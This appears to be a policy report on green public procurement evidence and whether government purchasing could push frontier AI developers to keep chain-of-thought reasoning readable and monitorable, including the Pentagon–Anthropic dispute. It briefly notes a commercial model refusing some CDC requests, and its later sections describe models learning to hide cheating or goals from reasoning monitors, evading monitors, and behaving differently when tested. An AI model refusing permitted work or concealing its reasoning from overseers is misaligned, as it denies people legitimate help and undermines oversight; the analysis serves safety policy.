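Krieger and Rainville think rigid thresholds are the likely cause, but their data can't show whether any tender cited a standard, or how. A simpler possibility is that a firm with two reasons to develop a greener product may still develop only one such product, so the two effects wouldn't add together even if every tender were well designed. The questionnaire asked what had driven firms' environmental innovations, so a firm that had introduced none had little reason to name a driver. This probably exaggerates all three figures.

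### Recycled content and emissions in the United States

*The greener, the better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) studies the US government's programme for buying products with recycled content, one of the statutory duties that survived the 2025 rewrite. The programme covers 61 kinds of product, including paper, park benches and construction materials, and about $88 billion of purchases a year, roughly a sixth of the federal total. Agencies must buy the product with the highest practicable recycled content. For many products, EPA publishes the range of recycled content already on sale as well as a minimum, because manufacturers might treat a minimum as all they need to meet.

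The researchers followed 1,023 listed companies that reported their emissions between 2007 and 2019, of which 356 won at least one green contract. Because companies won their first green contract in different years, the researchers could compare how each year's new winners changed after winning with how companies that never won changed over the same period. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, also assumes that companies couldn't predict exactly when they would first win.

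After a first green contract, a company's emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5 percent relative to the control group, with a confidence interval from under 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. The fall was significant from the second year. Labour productivity, measured as revenue per employee, rose by about 10 percent, but this took three to five years. Winners also began spending a larger share of their revenue on research and development. Chiappinelli and colleagues suggest that this spending led to both improvements.

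These effects are surprisingly large for such small contracts. The winners earned an average of $12.9 million a year from green contracts, about 0.04 percent of their total revenue of $30.9 billion. That is half the share of Apple's revenue that came from the federal government in about 2010. Emissions per dollar of assets fell more, by 13 percent, among companies that earned more than the median from green contracts, as one would expect if the contracts were responsible. But a company might also start bidding because it has just invested in using recycled materials, in which case its emissions would have fallen without the contract. The two groups had similar trends before the first win, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

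The estimated 21 percent fall in total emissions was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about 20 percent, so the study provides little evidence about the amount of pollution. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 5 percent fall in emissions per dollar of assets. Together, the two figures imply that winners' assets shrank by about 17 percent, yet winners were growing faster than other companies. The figure for total emissions is less precise and is probably the wrong one.

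### Which firms respond

*Public green demand and green innovation* (Fusillo, Orsatti and Scandura, 2025) covers innovative listed US companies from 2004 to 2016 and finds that more federal green purchasing also led to more green innovation. But the effect was mainly on processes and was stronger in larger and older firms, whereas Krieger and Zipperer found the opposite on both points.

| Study | Firms | Main result | Stronger effect in |
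|---|---|---|---|
| Krieger and Zipperer | German, 2008 and 2014 | Greener products up 20 points; no significant effect on processes | Firms with fewer than 250 employees |
| Krieger and Rainville | German, 2018–20 | Significantly greener products up 13 points where standards didn't matter | Larger firms |
| Chiappinelli and colleagues | Listed in the US, 2007–19 | Emissions per dollar of assets down 5%; no significant change in total emissions | Smaller firms (difference not significant) |
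| Fusillo and colleagues | Listed in the US, 2004–16 | More green innovation, mainly in processes | Larger and older firms |

The design of the programmes may explain the difference between the results for products and processes. Krieger and Zipperer suspect that German award criteria were mostly about products. A rule on recycled content, by contrast, affects what goes into a factory, so a manufacturer may have to change its production process. Results also depend on what is measured. The Utrecht study of Ladder contracts found an effect on the technical quality of patents but not on their number.

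The findings on firm size conflict less than they seem to. In Krieger and Zipperer's German study, "small" means fewer than 250 employees, while the smaller half of the American winners includes companies with up to roughly $16 billion in assets. Krieger and Zipperer estimated an effect of 25 percentage points for small firms and 11 for large ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ. Half of the large firms were introducing greener products anyway, so a yes-or-no question could detect less change among them. In the newer German survey, public requirements had a significant effect only in larger firms. These results don't support a general rule that small suppliers respond more.

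### Private sales and prices

Chiappinelli and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on crowding out, the possibility that government demand leaves private buyers with less of the green product. They approximated each company's private sales by subtracting its federal contracts from its total revenue, and found that these sales rose after the company's first green contract. Federal purchases of the winners' other products tended to fall, so some of the green sales replaced ordinary sales to the government.

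The evidence on private sales is only suggestive, because winners had already been growing faster before their first green contract. Total private revenue is also a poor measure of crowding out. If a paper company sends its recycled paper to federal agencies and sells more ordinary paper to private offices, its private revenue can rise even though private customers get less recycled paper. Crowding out can also affect customers of companies that never sell to the government, if the price of recycled fibre goes up. A proper test would need data on private purchases and prices of the green product itself.

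*It's not easy being green* (Brogaard, Gerasimova and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly six million US federal contracts from 2007 to 2024. Contracts with a green clause cost about 18 percent more than others for the same type of product, after adjusting for the agency, state and month. Other versions of the comparison put the premium as high as 43 percent. Agencies may apply green clauses mainly where they expect them to add little cost, which would make these estimates too low. A method meant to correct for this put the premium at 185 percent. Given this range, the safest conclusion is that green contracts cost more, by an uncertain amount.

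The premium fell from 20.7 percent the first time an agency bought a green version of a product in a given state to 5.7 percent on later purchases, and it disappeared after about ten purchases. Suppliers may have recovered their start-up costs early and then competed on price. But agencies might also have repeated only the purchases that turned out to be cheap, which could produce the same pattern even if no supplier cut its prices.

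Each additional green clause raised a federal contract's cost by about 15 percent, and contracts with green clauses needed more changes and ran late more often. Some of the extra cost may therefore come from federal paperwork, which private buyers of the same product can avoid.

### When competitors are the control group

The contractor studies measure whether a winning supplier changed, but a practice becomes normal only when the supplier's competitors adopt it too. Difference-in-differences can miss this spread. Suppose a green contract leads the winner to cut its emissions by 10 percent, and its competitors then do the same. If those competitors are the control group, the estimated effect is zero, even though the contract led both groups to cut emissions. The estimate would be 10 percent if the competitors had not responded to the contract.

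The comparison could also overstate the winner's progress, because a competitor that loses the contract may have less money for cleaner equipment. Chiappinelli and colleagues got similar results with other control groups, such as federal contractors that had never won a green contract, but these firms could also have copied the winners or lost business to them.

Orsatti, Perruchas and colleagues (2020) avoided part of the problem by studying whole local labour markets in the United States, including firms without contracts. According to Krieger and Zipperer's summary, 1 percent more green public spending in an area was associated with about 0.05 percent more green patents. The association was stronger where more local workers had jobs requiring abstract skills. The figures don't separate firms that won contracts from other firms in the same area, and an area with a strong green industry may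 win more green contracts to begin with.

A single contract can sometimes open a market. In 2010 Norway's transport ministry held a competition for a ferry that had to be at least 15 to 20 percent more energy-efficient than the existing diesel one. It led to the world's first large all-electric ferry, and by 2018 the builder, Fjellstrand, had 53 more orders for the same type. Krieger and Zipperer, who describe the case, don't separate public from private customers in those orders. The case also differs from the German tenders in their study, which rewarded an improvement but didn't require one.

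### Organic food and Swedish farmland

Sweden's organic food policy provides evidence on the effects of green procurement further up the supply chain. In 2006 the government set goals for the public sector to buy more organic food, so that more farmers would convert their land to organic farming. According to Krieger and Zipperer, *How Green Public Procurement can drive conversion of farmland* (Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund, 2020) found that public purchases increased both the amount of organic farmland and its share of all farmland.

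The area of organic farmland is a better measure of market-wide change than the performance of individual contractors, because it includes farms that never supply a public kitchen. But more organic land doesn't by itself mean that private buyers get more organic food. If schools and hospitals order the output of 1,000 hectares and farmers convert 1,000 hectares, public orders account for the whole increase.

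The result also seems to depend on the method. IAES's *Per-Olov Marklund, PhD* lists a paper by Marklund on the policy's effect on farmland in a 2018 conference programme. An abstract from that conference, apparently for the same paper, gives the opposite conclusion, that farm subsidies explained the growth in organic land and public purchases did not. The two influences are hard to separate because farmers could receive subsidies for the same conversion that public buyers were trying to encourage.

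Public kitchens pay for organic food rather than for organically farmed land, which weakens the incentive for farmers to convert to organic production. Jörgensen (2021), in *Stimulating green production through the public procurement of final products*, found that some of the money does not reach Swedish organic farmers, which makes the policy less cost-effective. A subsidy paid per hectare goes directly to the farmer who decides whether to convert.

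In a later doctoral thesis, described in SLU's *The public sector can contribute to increased organic food production* (2021), Lindström concluded that researchers still knew too little about how shoppers respond to organic prices and how shops set them. Without that information, it is hard to say whether public orders made organic food cheaper for households by expanding supply or more expensive by competing for it.

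## Governments as buyers of frontier AI

When the US government asked for Energy Star computers in 1993, it bought perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the computers sold in the country. Its share of frontier AI sales is probably smaller. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in late 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### Who sells and who buys

Only a few companies train the most capable models. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

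PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 percent in June and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

The best-documented government contract is much smaller. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department could spend far less than that. Spread evenly over the two years, the full amount would be $25 million a quarter.

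| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 0.5% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 0.15% |

*The most the Pentagon agreement could have contributed at an even pace. The department cancelled its contracts in March 2026, so the last two rows are hypothetical.*

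By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning the agreement's full $200 million in a little over a day. To account for even 5 percent of its sales that quarter, the government would have had to spend $850 million, 34 times the agreement's quarterly average.

The agreement doesn't cover everything agencies bought. The Pentagon mostly reached Claude through other companies' platforms, so some of its spending would appear under a contractor's name. Civilian agencies also bought Claude but paid very little at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI had made a similar offer days earlier.

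Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is the nearest thing to an upper limit on the government's share. If it means $2 billion to $5 billion, and fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the loss would be 4 to 10 percent of the year's revenue. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the harm was large, and the figure includes what contractors buy for themselves. A reasonable estimate of the government's own share before the dispute is therefore between close to zero and a few percent.

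No comparable estimate is possible for the other developers. The Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. The four ceilings together equal less than five days of Anthropic's recent revenue. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so federal AI contracts matter even less to their total sales. SpaceX, by contrast, also launches satellites and astronauts for the government, so it has far more federal business to protect than its AI sales alone.

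### What federal buyers ask for

Most federal conditions concern security, permitted uses, documents or a model's answers. Before the dispute, Anthropic had obtained the government's highest cloud security authorisation for unclassified work and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. These checks help show that a supplier can protect sensitive information, but they were not designed to establish whether a model hides its aims.

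The Pentagon also tests each new model Anthropic supplies. The department and outside cloud companies try it on prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. They provide more information about the effects of training than a security certificate does, but they measure only how a model behaves during a test, and a scheming model might behave differently when tested.

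In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause prevents a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows.

Two rules for the wider government do cover how developers build their models. In one, from April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training publicly available models on non-public government data without permission. This rule restricts the data but leaves the training method to the developer.

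President Trump's Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, went further by telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It said developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, so a developer might have to change its training to comply. But it let suppliers show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and it discouraged agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. The budget office's guidance that December accordingly asked mainly for documents and a way to report bad answers.

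The order shows that a federal buyer can set a condition on what developers build into a model. But it concerned political neutrality, and neither it nor the data rule requires developers to train models not to scheme.

### The dispute over terms of use

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about how customers may use a finished model. The government wanted the supplier's restrictions reduced, so this was not a case of a public buyer demanding a safer product.

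American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it had no access to the models once they were installed and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

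Anthropic also already had a separate government line, Claude Gov, whereas computer manufacturers in 1993 had good reason to avoid having one. The difference between the government and commercial models matters in practice. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

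In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new internal AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company objected to the surveillance uses partly because existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, so lawful uses could still go too far.

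The department saw this as a supplier trying to control military decisions. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company may decline military business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei replied that the Pentagon made military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

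On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the department would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

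Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

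GSA removed Claude from its shared AI service that day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others followed. On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk. That morning, the official negotiating for the department emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The department raised a concern about training in its justification for the ban, but not in its contract demand. In an internal memorandum, it described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. In court, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivery. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other such model, but it no longer trusted Anthropic. The court noted that the department never explained in its record why its own tests would fail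 to find hidden biases.

That gap is relevant to any purchase of safer training. A buyer that suspects a supplier of hiding something in a model can test the model, inspect how the supplier trained it, or choose another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed, but both rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not its power to ask for particular training.

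| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| First decision | Blocked the measures, March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. It also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The court accepted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, but found the measures it took beyond that unlawful.

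The appeals court considered the other law and deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In April the court had described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

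MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that after the spring decisions Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

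### What happened to Anthropic's private sales

Losing the Pentagon as a customer didn't stop private customers from buying much more from Anthropic. The company's revenue rose by about 144 percent in the quarter after the ban and by another 47 percent the next quarter.

The totals can't show whether Anthropic would have sold more without the dispute. Demand for AI was growing so fast that even a $1 billion loss could go unnoticed in a quarter when sales rose by $6.9 billion. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Nolan attributes part of the slowdown to lower prices and discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue. The California court had also blocked most of the measures within a month, so customers faced the full ban only briefly.

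There is direct evidence of some damage. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, although that agency was not part of the dispute. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

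Contractors had more to lose than Anthropic's other customers. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $2 million on Claude. If using Claude lowers its expected Pentagon revenue by even 1 percent, the expected loss is $5 million, more than it spends on Claude. The government could therefore influence purchases many times larger than its own.

Hegseth's first announcement tried to order contractors to drop Claude even from their private work, so a contractor that obeyed it would not be an example of spillover. The formal designation covered only work for the Pentagon. A contractor that responded by also dropping Claude from its private work would be an example of spillover, because the rule didn't require it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider doing this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling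 Means For Gov't Contractors*. It is unclear how many did.

Anthropic still regarded the dispute as a commercial threat in October. Its share prospectus warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Companies routinely tell investors that government policy could hurt their business (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026), so such warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

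Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contracts rather than drop two clauses from its terms of use. It said that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. It could afford to refuse because the Pentagon accounted for a small share of its revenue. If spending was spread evenly, the 16 months left on the Pentagon agreement were worth at most about $133 million, less than one day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter. Apple also had little federal revenue at stake, but it had returned to the EPEAT register within about two weeks and gave up almost nothing by returning.

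### What private customers and insurers ask for

Large companies usually want proof that a software supplier will protect their data. The common forms are a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines controls such as limits on data access, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Neither restricts how a developer trains its models.

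ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, comes closer. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard requires an organisation to assess its systems' effects on people, document how it designs them, and keep track of the data used to develop them. Like the Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder, it certifies how a company is run and leaves many of the goals to the company. An auditor can check that a developer has a process for dealing with the risk of deception, but the standard doesn't prescribe a training method or a maximum rate of scheming.

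Customers have also been pressing for lower costs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent reported that AI had saved them less than 10 percent. Buyers disappointed with their savings may be reluctant to pay more for a property they can't observe. The business customers who contacted Anthropic in the spring were worried about the consequences of the government's actions, and the court's account doesn't mention any of them asking how Claude was trained.

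Insurers could ask harder questions, since they would pay for some of the damage, but so far many can avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

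A few specialists are trying to insure AI by testing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It combines audits of a company's safeguards with repeated tests of how its agents behave. The standard is largely for companies that build products on frontier models. These companies can add filters and limit what an agent may do, but they usually have no control over how the developer trained the model.

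## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

A government that wants to buy models trained more safely would have to name a training practice in its contracts. For example, it could require developers not to penalise a model's visible reasoning. Most frontier models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and people or other AI models can read it for signs of cheating or deception. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, a developer could lower the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. The model may then learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

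The industry already supports the practice in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in a paper also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A government would therefore be backing an existing norm, as the US government did with Energy Star in 1993.

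| Condition | Environmental cases | Frontier AI | Compared with the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer share | 26% of building maintenance and repair; 5–10% of computers in 1993; about 0.1% of Apple's revenue | Between almost nothing and a few percent of Anthropic's revenue | Worse than most |
| Cost of complying | Almost nothing for sleep mode and low standby power; about 18% more for federal contracts with green clauses | Weeks of staff time today; possibly a large share of computing costs later | As good, for now |
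| Benefit to other customers | Higher rents for green buildings; nothing visible in certified timber | Nothing visible in the product | Like timber |
| Ease of checking | Laboratory test for refrigerators; audits of forests and traders for timber | Requires access to training code and records | Worse |
| Number of suppliers | More than 500 Energy Star companies by 1994; five timber schemes | About five American developers | Could help or hurt |
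| Need for coordinated investment | Strong for green buildings and ethanol fuel; weak for standby power | Weak for the practice, strong for auditing | Partly similar |
| Steadiness of demand | Energy Star duty in statute since 2005; EPEAT duty dropped in 2025 | Federal AI terms changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 | Worse |

### What the practice costs

Developers can avoid training against a model's reasoning mainly by being careful. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that let the reward system see the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected two earlier models. Redwood guessed that a few person-hours of checking would have revealed it, and that a couple of person-weeks would have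 produced a process to catch most other such errors. Even a hundred times that much work would be about four person-years, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it after building a system to detect such training automatically, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Both were accidents, not attempts to save money. Redwood also says that readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic. A purchasing condition might therefore help just by giving staff a stronger reason to check.

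Keeping the reasoning readable is a broader goal and can cost more. Developers pay for the computing behind every word of reasoning, so they have a reason to reward brevity. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reason more briefly, then had another AI model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A further round of training, which rewarded reasoning that gave a reader more information about the coming answer, recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

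A purchasing rule would need careful wording. A strict rule might forbid rewarding brevity, because doing so mildly penalizes reasoning. But a ban on rewarding the reasoning in any way would also forbid the training that repaired the damage.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what is lost by choosing a model that is easier to monitor. The company's researchers found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform nearly as well as a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but needed more computing. The tax may vary a lot from case to case. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), mathematical ability and readable mathematical reasoning rose together in one small model and moved in opposite directions in another.

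The tax could become very large if developers learned to build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A co-author of IAPS's policy paper asked an informal group of technical safety researchers how efficient such models would be, compared with models that reason in words, by the time AI matches human abilities. Their median guess was ten times as efficient, though the guesses varied hugely. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by the same co-author, suggests that above a factor of about three, companies would probably adopt unreadable reasoning whatever they had agreed. A rule against penalising reasoning would not prevent this, because the models would produce little reasoning text to penalise.

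The readability of models' reasoning is already declining. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving it a core research goal but reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitors when instructed to. Flawed rewards can also make reasoning less revealing, even when they apply only to outputs. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models for the wrong outputs, and a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the resulting cheating. A developer could therefore follow the rule and still deliver a model whose reasoning reveals little, much as an Energy Star computer could have a sleep feature but never use it.

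### What an outsider could verify

A buyer can't check the practice by using the product. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google's programming interface returns only a coded signature. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing the full reasoning because developers might then feel pressure to tidy it up for the public. Refrigerators don't raise this problem, because testing them doesn't change how much electricity they use.

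Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose giving qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture. They also want developers to report four measurements:

- how easily a person can read the reasoning
- how well it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
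- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that could otherwise see only the model's actions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some of this, but not all of it. Developers set a precedent for access in early 2026, when they shared raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of many of its own tests and the code for scoring them.

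Tests of a finished model still can't establish how the developer trained it. After its accident, OpenAI reported that monitorability scores had stayed fairly steady through the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer found this mostly reassuring but described a case the scores could miss. If the model mentioned a hidden desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and lost reward only then, it could learn to stop mentioning the desire while its scores stayed the same.

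To judge how likely this was, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer concluded that the published evidence would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Inspecting the training would be more direct. An auditor could pick episodes at random and check what the reward system received. If 8 percent of episodes exposed the reasoning, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. But an earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, so the same sample would have had at most a 1 percent chance of catching it. A 95 percent chance would have required at least about 30,000 episodes. Redwood Research suggests automating the search by changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes.

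Sampling works only if the auditor can draw from the records of all training runs, and a dishonest developer could leave one out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For the leading companies they recommend the second level, which requires more access than the best current practice. An audit today could therefore catch a careless developer much more reliably than a dishonest one. Such an audit would still be useful, because the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidents.

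An audit of rewards also wouldn't reveal whether a model can do much of its reasoning outside the text it writes. A buyer who cared about that would need a separate condition, such as a requirement for the externally verified reports on model architecture described in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*.

### When complying for everyone pays

A calculation shows when a purchasing condition would change what all customers get. Suppose a developer earns a share *g* of its revenue from government and a share *s* from private customers who, like the government, will leave unless it complies. It keeps a margin *m* on each dollar. Complying for all customers costs *c*, and making a separate version for government costs *k*, both as shares of total revenue.

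If the developer ignores the condition, it loses profit of *m*(*g* + *s*), so complying for everyone is more profitable if *c* is less than that. A separate version for the government keeps the government's business but loses the private customers who insist on compliance, so it costs *k* + *ms*. Complying for everyone is better than making a separate version if *c* is less than *k* + *ms*.

The following numbers are hypothetical. With a margin of 0.5 and a government share of 0.05, a developer would accept compliance costs of up to 2.5 percent of revenue if no private customers insist on compliance. The limit rises to 12.5 percent if private customers worth 20 percent of revenue insist on it. Suppose general compliance costs 2 percent of revenue (*c* = 0.02) and a separate version costs 0.5 percent (*k* = 0.005).

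| Developer's choice | Profit if *s* = 0 | Profit if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the condition | $47.50 | $37.50 |
| Make a separate government version | **$49.50** | $39.50 |
| Comply for everyone | $48.00 | **$48.00** |

*Profit per $100 of original revenue, with the best choice in bold*

The government gets what it asked for in both columns, but other customers get it only in the second. The outcome changes from the first column to the second when *s* exceeds (*c* − *k*)/*m*, which is 3 percent here. The government's own share doesn't appear in that formula, and that share hardly affected the same choice for computer manufacturers in 1993.

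The calculation assumes that the private customers can't buy the government version. If they could, the developer might sell it to them and leave the ordinary model unchanged for everyone else. Making the model comply for all customers would then be profitable only if it cost less than a separate version.

The norm against penalising a model's reasoning passes even this stricter test. The process takes a few weeks of staff time, while a developer that wanted to penalise reasoning only in its commercial model would have to repeat much of its reinforcement learning for the government's version. Government purchases could be enough to make compliance worthwhile even if they were a very small share of the developer's revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic would have been worth at most 0.15 percent of the company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. At a 50 percent profit margin,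 the profit at stake would be about $50 million a year, far more than the process would cost.

A developer could lose more by giving up a much more efficient kind of model than by losing the buyers who object to it. Suppose the computing needed to serve customers costs 30 percent of revenue, and unreadable reasoning would make it three times as efficient. That would save 20 percent of revenue, well above the limit of 12.5 percent. With a government share of 5 percent and no private support, a developer would forgo an efficiency gain of at most about 9 percent. If private customers worth another 20 percent of revenue added their support, that would rise to about 70 percent.

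These figures leave out sales lost to a rival that uses the extra efficiency to offer a better model. A separate version may also become cheap to produce. The repair training that Anwar and colleagues tested starts from an existing model, so a developer might apply it only to the copy it sells to government.

### Waiting for each other and racing each other

Architects and property developers in California could both gain once someone started building green. An AI developer, however, might gain by being the first to stop keeping its model's reasoning readable. A single large order can't solve that problem, because buyers have to keep rewarding readable reasoning for as long as AI developers could gain by abandoning it.

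Davies and Bearman think shared disclosure would help by assuring each developer that its rivals bear the same burden. But they acknowledge that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reduced readability drew considerable scrutiny.

Auditing resembles green building more closely. An auditor needs specialised staff and secure ways to handle a developer's secrets before it can sell an audit, and developers have little reason to commission audits that their customers don't ask for. Governments could create the first demand by requiring audits in public contracts, which Brundage and colleagues expect could speed up the auditing market's growth. Auditors could then offer the same skills to insurers and private buyers, much as LEED-trained architects could.

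Simcoe and Toffel gave three warnings about their result. Two apply to AI training, because the government buys little and the practice brings customers few direct benefits. The third, about mature standards, doesn't apply to AI auditing, because developers and auditors are still working out the rules.

### A market of about five developers

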